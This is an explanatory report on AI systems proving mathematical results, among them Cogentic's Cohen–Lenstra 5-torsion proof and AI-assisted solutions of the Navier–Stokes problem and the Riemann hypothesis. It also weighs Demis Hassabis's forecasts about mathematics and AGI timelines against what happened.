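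Each solved problem cost a few hundred dollars in model usage, not counting the 344 failures. If each failure cost as much as a success, including them would make the price per solution about 39 times higher, and they may well have cost more because Nexus kept going until it reached a limit. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding the tractable problems cost a significant amount. They later found that a much simpler agent, with only Gemini and Lean, could solve all nine, although it cost more on the hardest ones. AlphaProof alone solved none. Most of Nexus's ability therefore seems to come from Gemini, the general model, and Lean's feedback.

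Nexus had a higher success rate on conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, proving 44 of 492. Gemini translated the conjectures into Lean. To catch bad translations, the team made Nexus first prove that each formal definition gave the right opening terms of the sequence, and people reviewed the successful proofs.

People still had to judge what some questions meant. Nexus solved a version of a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green using real-valued functions, but Green had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and Nexus proved that it worked.

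### Cogentic's six papers

Cogentic organises its agents rather like a research group. According to *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, a coordinator splits a problem into several directions, and separate agents try to prove it in parallel. Some reviewers look for flaws in each draft, while others compare drafts to find shared mistakes. All reviewers treat a step as wrong until they can confirm it. If a draft fails but contains a sound lemma, Cogentic saves the lemma in a permanent record, along with the dead ends.

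The six papers of November 2026 run to 274 pages. 杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*, summarises them.

| Subject | What Cogentic proved | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring whole numbers, with random choices | A better guaranteed running time, the first improvement since 1992 | No faster on real computers |
| Factoring without random choices | The first guaranteed running time below exponential | A theoretical result |
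| Two-player games | A fast method for strategies within 1/5 of equilibrium, where earlier ones stopped at about 1/3 | Doesn't find exact equilibria |
| Discrete logarithms, a problem used in cryptography | A better guaranteed running time in certain finite fields | Cryptographers stopped using these fields after 2014 |
| Log-rank conjecture, on how much two computers must communicate | A very slight improvement on a bound that had stood for over a decade | Far from the full conjecture |
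| Rebuilding a graph from copies that each lack one edge | The 1964 conjecture holds if edges outnumber vertices by a large enough fixed factor | Leaves sparser graphs open |

The first factoring result is a good example of progress that matters to theorists and nobody else. Computer scientists write the time needed to factor a number *N* roughly as

exp( *c* · (ln *N*)^α · (ln ln *N*)^(1−α) ).

If α is 1, the time grows exponentially with the number of digits, and if α is 0, it grows only as a power of that number. The best proven value had been 1/2. The number field sieve, used in practice, seems to achieve 1/3, but its analysis relies on unproven assumptions. Cogentic proved 1/3 without those assumptions. But the constant *c* for its method is far larger than the sieve's value of about 1.92, so the new method does not threaten encryption.

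### The Cohen–Lenstra proof

Whole numbers break into primes in only one way, but this fails in many larger number systems. If we add √−5 to the whole numbers, for instance, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks up further. Systems like this belong to imaginary quadratic fields, which are formed by adding the square root of a negative number to the fractions. Every such field has a class group, a finite group that measures how badly unique factorisation fails.

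The 5-torsion of the class group is the set of elements that give the identity when combined with themselves five times. The class group of the field of √−5 has two elements, and only the identity qualifies, so its 5-torsion has size 1. The class group of the field of √−47 has five elements, all of which qualify, so its 5-torsion has size 5.

Cogentic proved that the average size over all imaginary quadratic fields is exactly 2. If the size were always 1 or 5, that average would mean one field in four had size 5. Sizes of 25 and above also occur, but rarely.

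Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted in 1984 that the average would be 2 for every odd prime. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had proved this for 3 in 1971. For 5, nobody had shown even that the average stays bounded as the list of fields grows. The best earlier bound, from 2000, grew roughly like *X*^(1/4), where *X* measures how far the list extends.

Cogentic first reduced this growth to a power of log *X*, then proved that the average is bounded. The team prompted it to continue towards the exact value, and it showed that the average is greater than 1 and finally that it equals 2.

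When the group operation is written as addition, an element *x* of the 5-torsion satisfies 5*x* = 0. One of Cogentic's ideas was to call the double of *x* *y*, which gives two equations, 2*x* = *y* and 2*y* = 4*x* = −*x*. Together they are equivalent to 5*x* = 0, but they turn a counting problem of degree five into a linked pair of degree three, the degree that mathematicians could already handle for the prime 3. The remaining count was still difficult, and Cogentic used ergodic theory, the study of how moving systems behave in the long run, to show that its errors cancel.

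Carlo Pagano, of Concordia University and DeepMind, was the only human collaborator. He guided the work, but Cogentic finished the 5-torsion proof before he understood enough of it to identify the central idea. Pagano then turned that idea into a general method for any odd prime and gave it to the agents. Cogentic used the method to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and write a companion paper on 3-torsion. Radar Digital reports that the companion paper implies that 3 divides the size of the class group for a positive proportion of quadratic fields. Aletheia 2 used the same approach to improve the bound for 7, but the conjecture remains open for that prime. The headline of Faisal (2026), *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*, overstates the result, because the proof covers only one prime.

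### Importance, autonomy and selection

Feng and colleagues proposed rating AI results separately for importance and autonomy. Their importance scale runs from 0 (suitable as a student exercise) to 4 (a once-in-a-generation breakthrough). In February 2026 they rated three of Aletheia's new Erdős answers 0 and its answer to Problem 1051 1. They rated the eigenweights paper 2, a very broad level for publishable research. They rated nothing 3, the level for work that would merit publication in one of the top five general mathematics journals.

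The Cohen–Lenstra proof probably belongs at 3. No journal has accepted it yet, but specialists had wanted the result for decades and had made little progress towards it. If the rating is right, DeepMind's systems went from publishable work to a major advance in about ten months.

The more important results have not consistently been the more autonomous ones. The AI found the eigenweights formula alone, but Lackenby's group theory result depended on a repair he made. In the two Cohen–Lenstra papers, Cogentic supplied the central mathematics of the 5-torsion proof, while the 3-torsion paper relied on a method that Pagano had extracted and generalised. A person chose the question in every case.

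The success rates depend heavily on which problems the systems tried.

| System and problems | Tried | Succeeded | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 study | 67 | 23 improvements | 34% |
| Aletheia, Erdős problems | 700 | 4 new answers | 0.6% |
| Aletheia, First Proof | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, integer sequences | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |

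Aletheia's two rates differ by a factor of about a hundred, so we can't use either to predict how it would do on a problem that a mathematician picked at random from their own work. Nexus's rate on the Erdős problems is about four times Aletheia's, but Nexus used a newer model and tried only problems that somebody had already written in Lean, so the difference doesn't show that Nexus is four times better.

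Erdős problems are also over-represented in the wider record. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of claims that AI has solved open problems, lists 50 such claims, 14 of them explicitly about Erdős problems. These problems are convenient targets because they are short to state and already collected on one website. Cogentic's recent problems are harder and more varied, but Google released the results as finished papers, without listing the problems Cogentic failed to solve.

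## What Hassabis and Kohli predicted, and what happened

In January 2025 Hassabis said that DeepMind was "close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem" and that the world would see within a year to 18 months. That set a deadline of July 2026. The Spanish newspaper El País quoted the remark in June 2025, in an article about DeepMind's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

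Few people expected a solution so soon. In January 2025, the forecast on the public forecasting site Metaculus was 0.8% for the question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*. The question covered only the period to July 2025, so the comparison with Hassabis's forecast is rough. Nguyễn (2025) shared the El País article on a forum for Lean users in *DeepMind and Navier Stokes*, and one of them replied, "I'll believe it when I see it."

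### The search for a blowup

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*,  with ∇ · *u* = 0.

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity (internal friction) and *f* any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid and the right side adds up the forces on it. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed.

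The difficult term is (*u* · ∇)*u*, because it multiplies the velocity by the velocity's own rate of change, so a fast flow can make itself faster. In a much simpler equation with this kind of feedback, a quantity *y* starts at 1 and grows at the rate *y*², so *y* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. Mathematicians call this a blowup. Viscosity works against blowups by smoothing the flow, and the Millennium problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can blow up anyway.

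Many researchers begin with the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. In September 2025 a team from DeepMind and several universities reported new blowups in the Euler equations for a fluid inside a cylinder, and in an equation for flow through porous material. Google DeepMind (2025) credits Kohli and others, including Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, two mathematicians who led the work with DeepMind.

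The team looked for self-similar blowups, in which the flow keeps the same shape while it shrinks and intensifies. They could then solve for the shape and the rate at which it shrinks instead of following the fluid through time. A small neural network, with thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, represents the shape. The program puts the network's output into the equations, measures how far the two sides are from equal, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. According to passages of the paper that forum members quoted in Nguyễn's thread, about three hours on one graphics chip reduced the largest error to around 10⁻⁸.

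The new blowups were unstable, meaning that the slightest change to the starting flow prevents them. Ordinary simulations tend to miss unstable blowups because every rounding error slightly changes the flow. Mathematicians expected any blowup in a fluid without walls to be unstable, so learning to find them was a sensible step towards solving the prize problem.

It was still a long way from a solution. The results were numerical. The team considered them precise enough to support a computer-assisted proof, but Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* reported that such a proof might take years. The prize problem also differs in that it concerns a viscous fluid without walls.

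In February 2026 three mathematicians identified a more basic difficulty in a preprint. DeepMind's method assumes that the fluid spins symmetrically around a central axis, which makes the computation manageable. They proved that practically any Euler blowup with this symmetry disappears once viscosity is added. "For axial symmetry, it would really require a miracle," said one of the three, Vlad Vicol of New York University. Vicol still thought DeepMind's programme might find an Euler blowup in a fluid without walls, which he said would be "an incredible achievement".

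On 26 August 2026, after Hassabis's deadline had passed, Brown University (2026) described Gómez-Serrano's work as ongoing. His AI approach had found singularities in related equations but none in the Navier–Stokes equations.

### OpenAI's proof

OpenAI announced a solution thirteen days later, on 8 September. According to its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems. It had a new internal model that was doing unusually well in mathematics, so it set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems.

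The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and proving any one of them settles it. Versions A and B state that flows always stay smooth, while C and D state that they can break down. OpenAI assigned the two possibilities to separate groups of agents. It also gave its agents some "easier" problems, and nearly 100 agents found a blowup in the Euler equations, with no outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution as a starting point. A group of about 10,000 agents proved C and D 88 hours after the first agents started. The Lean version took another 17 hours.

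Versions C and D allow an outside force *f*, provided it is smooth, so one can work backwards by choosing an incompressible flow that blows up and calculating the *f* that balances the equation. But *f* will normally blow up too. For *f* to stay smooth, the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms must all grow without limit and yet cancel almost perfectly. OpenAI's flow, which achieves this, is a vortex that spirals inward and becomes longer and thinner as it speeds up.

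Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid who build a blowup from an infinite sequence of layers. Each layer is well behaved and needs only a smooth force, but in their constructions the combined force was not smooth. The AI-assisted proofs overcame that obstacle. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa work without computer simulation, so the successful approach drew little on the one DeepMind had taken.

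Buckmaster had also changed his approach. He had spent almost a year working with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex (Willison, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). By 22 August the pair had a Lean-checked proof of blowup for the Euler equations with an outside force. They published it hours before OpenAI's announcement because word of their progress had leaked.

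In his statement, Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI might have benefited from work the pair did using its products. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen that work, but said it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's usage had helped improve its models. It recognised the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) presents the dispute as a question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

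On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. It got little attention because on the same day Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the Lean proof is 17 million lines long and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

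### How the forecast did

If Hassabis meant that DeepMind would solve the problem, he was wrong. "Close" was also too strong, since twenty months later the project had found blowups only in related equations. One of the project's leaders later solved the problem, but with Anthropic's model and an Anthropic mathematician.

On timing, he was nearly right about AI in general. OpenAI's announcement came five to ten weeks after the 18 months ran out, depending on which day in January one counts from. That was a small miss compared with most other predictions. On Metaculus, isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, asked only whether AI would solve the next problem, whenever that happened, and in November 2025 forecasters put the probability at 38%. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Metaculus users in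 July 2026 expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they still expected it in 2035.

The words El País quoted could refer to any of the six problems then open. If Hassabis meant Navier–Stokes, as the project suggests, he picked the one that was solved first. He probably deserves some credit for this, since Scientific American notes that experts had once said the problem was centuries out of reach.

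He seems to have been wrong about the kind of AI that would do it. DeepMind's fluid project used small networks built for one purpose, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic used general language models. Earlier general models had solved other well-known problems. An OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture in May (Fortune, 2026), and in July Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing question in algebra. DeepMind has since also succeeded with general models, as with Cogentic's case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, but in 2026 both rivals solved more famous problems than it did.

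### The harder test

Hassabis also says that proving other people's conjectures isn't the real test of intelligence. The dates matter because, if he had begun saying this after machines started to prove famous conjectures, he would seem to have raised the standard in response.

Hassabis made the earliest statement in October 2024, in a telephone interview just after he heard about his Nobel Prize. According to the Nobel Prize website's page *Demis Hassabis*, he said that AI systems couldn't find the right question, hypothesis or conjecture, which had to come from scientists. In January 2025, the month of the Millennium forecast, he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that he had "always" had a benchmark for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human. The system should invent its own hypotheses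 or conjectures, "not just prove existing ones". He asked whether it could invent Go, or come up with relativity from the information Einstein had.

Hassabis described much the same test to Perrigo (2025) in April 2025, in *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame*. In July, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*) that it is harder to come up with a really good conjecture than to prove it.

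All of these statements came after DeepMind's silver-standard Olympiad score in July 2024 and more than a year before the Navier–Stokes proof. The first three also came before the gold-standard score in July 2025. Hassabis had already set a harder test for machines while he was still predicting that they would pass the easier one.

He has complained about uneven ability for just as long. He told Kantrowitz in January 2025 that the models were very strong in some things and "surprisingly weak" in others, and that AGI would have to be consistent. He still held that view after the Olympiad gold. On DeepMind's podcast that December, transcribed by Versolexis, he called the systems "jagged intelligences", perhaps at PhD level in some subjects and below high-school level in others, and said they still couldn't play a decent game of chess.

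By October 2026, a month after the Navier–Stokes proof, Hassabis had made the relativity test more exact. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The outcome would be easy to recognise, but the experiment would be hard to run because there is far less text from before 1911 than today's models train on, and a few stray pages of later physics could spoil the result.

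The Riemann proof falls somewhere between the two bars. Claude didn't pose the question, which was 167 years old. But Terence Tao had said in March 2026 that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge's account suggests that Claude found something like this. He had steered the work towards a setting where two different ideas might combine, and then, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". That sounds like the inventiveness Hassabis said was missing, though Williams points out that the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to say yet how much new mathematics it contains.

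### His dates for AGI

Hassabis has repeatedly estimated when AGI will arrive. *Google DeepMind CEO* (heise online) reports his estimate from early 2026, and *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026), a Chinese news report, collects the later ones.

| When he spoke | His estimate | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Probably three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Five to ten years at the earliest | 2031 to 2036 |
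| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | 2028 to 2032 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

The dates Hassabis gave in October fall entirely within the range he gave in January 2025. Over that period he moved his estimate later, then returned to roughly where he began. 澎湃新闻 calls the October estimate his most urgent so far, and Hassabis said he was "updating nearer and nearer", but both descriptions are true only of 2026.

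It is also unclear how much mathematics had to do with the change. One reason 澎湃新闻 gives for it is progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company Hassabis runs, which plans its first human trials. He also said he hoped to sit down with an AGI and some great human scientists and work out the next layer of physical law.

### Kohli's collaborator

Kohli predicted that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem but didn't say when. It has now done so, though this was a much safer prediction than Hassabis's forecast of Nobel-level breakthroughs within five years, which has until about 2031 to come true.

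Kohli and Hassabis also differ in emphasis, with Hassabis asking what a machine could discover without us and Kohli usually writing about what it can do for a scientist. In October 2025, when DeepMind launched its AI for Math Initiative with a group of research institutes, Kohli presented AI as a collaborator for mathematicians. But Hassabis also spoke in his Nobel interview of the best scientists "paired with these kinds of tools", and his ideal physics team includes humans.

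"Collaborator" was a fair description of AlphaEvolve, the system DeepMind's mathematicians were using in 2025. The word fits less well now that Cogentic can write papers from a single prompt.

The Navier–Stokes proof is a harder case. OpenAI's staff chose the problem, divided its versions among the agents, decided when to concentrate on it and passed useful ideas between groups. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) stresses that OpenAI's paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. But the staff's work was more like managing a research institute than doing the mathematics, and lasted less than a week. Alpöge was much more closely involved in the mathematics of the Riemann proof, and even he describes being left behind. Humans have kept more of the role Kohli emphasises, choosing a problem and stating it precisely, than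 of the work of finding the proof.

### Who gains from such forecasts

Companies have a reason to predict breakthroughs, because forecasts attract investors, customers and staff, and wrong ones do them little harm. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) applies this suspicion even to finished results, saying the Riemann announcement "could have been pre-IPO", meaning timed to help a sale of shares. DeepMind isn't selling shares of its own, but Google sells access to its models.

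Lean checks a finished proof the same way, whoever wrote it and whatever they hoped to gain. A share sale might explain when a company announced a theorem, but it can't make a false theorem pass the check.

Forecasts need a different defence, and the best one is their record. People with no commercial interest did worse. Williams reports that even after Navier–Stokes was solved, superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would follow by the end of 2026. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Hassabis also doesn't always give the forecast that would please investors. In early 2026 he estimated that AGI was five to ten years away, which was longer than his estimate a year before.

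This defence works better for his view of the whole field than for what he said about his own company. An optimist will look wise whenever progress is fast, whatever the reason for the optimism. But his claim to be "close", which turned out to be wrong, drew on inside knowledge of a project that outsiders couldn't examine in January 2025.
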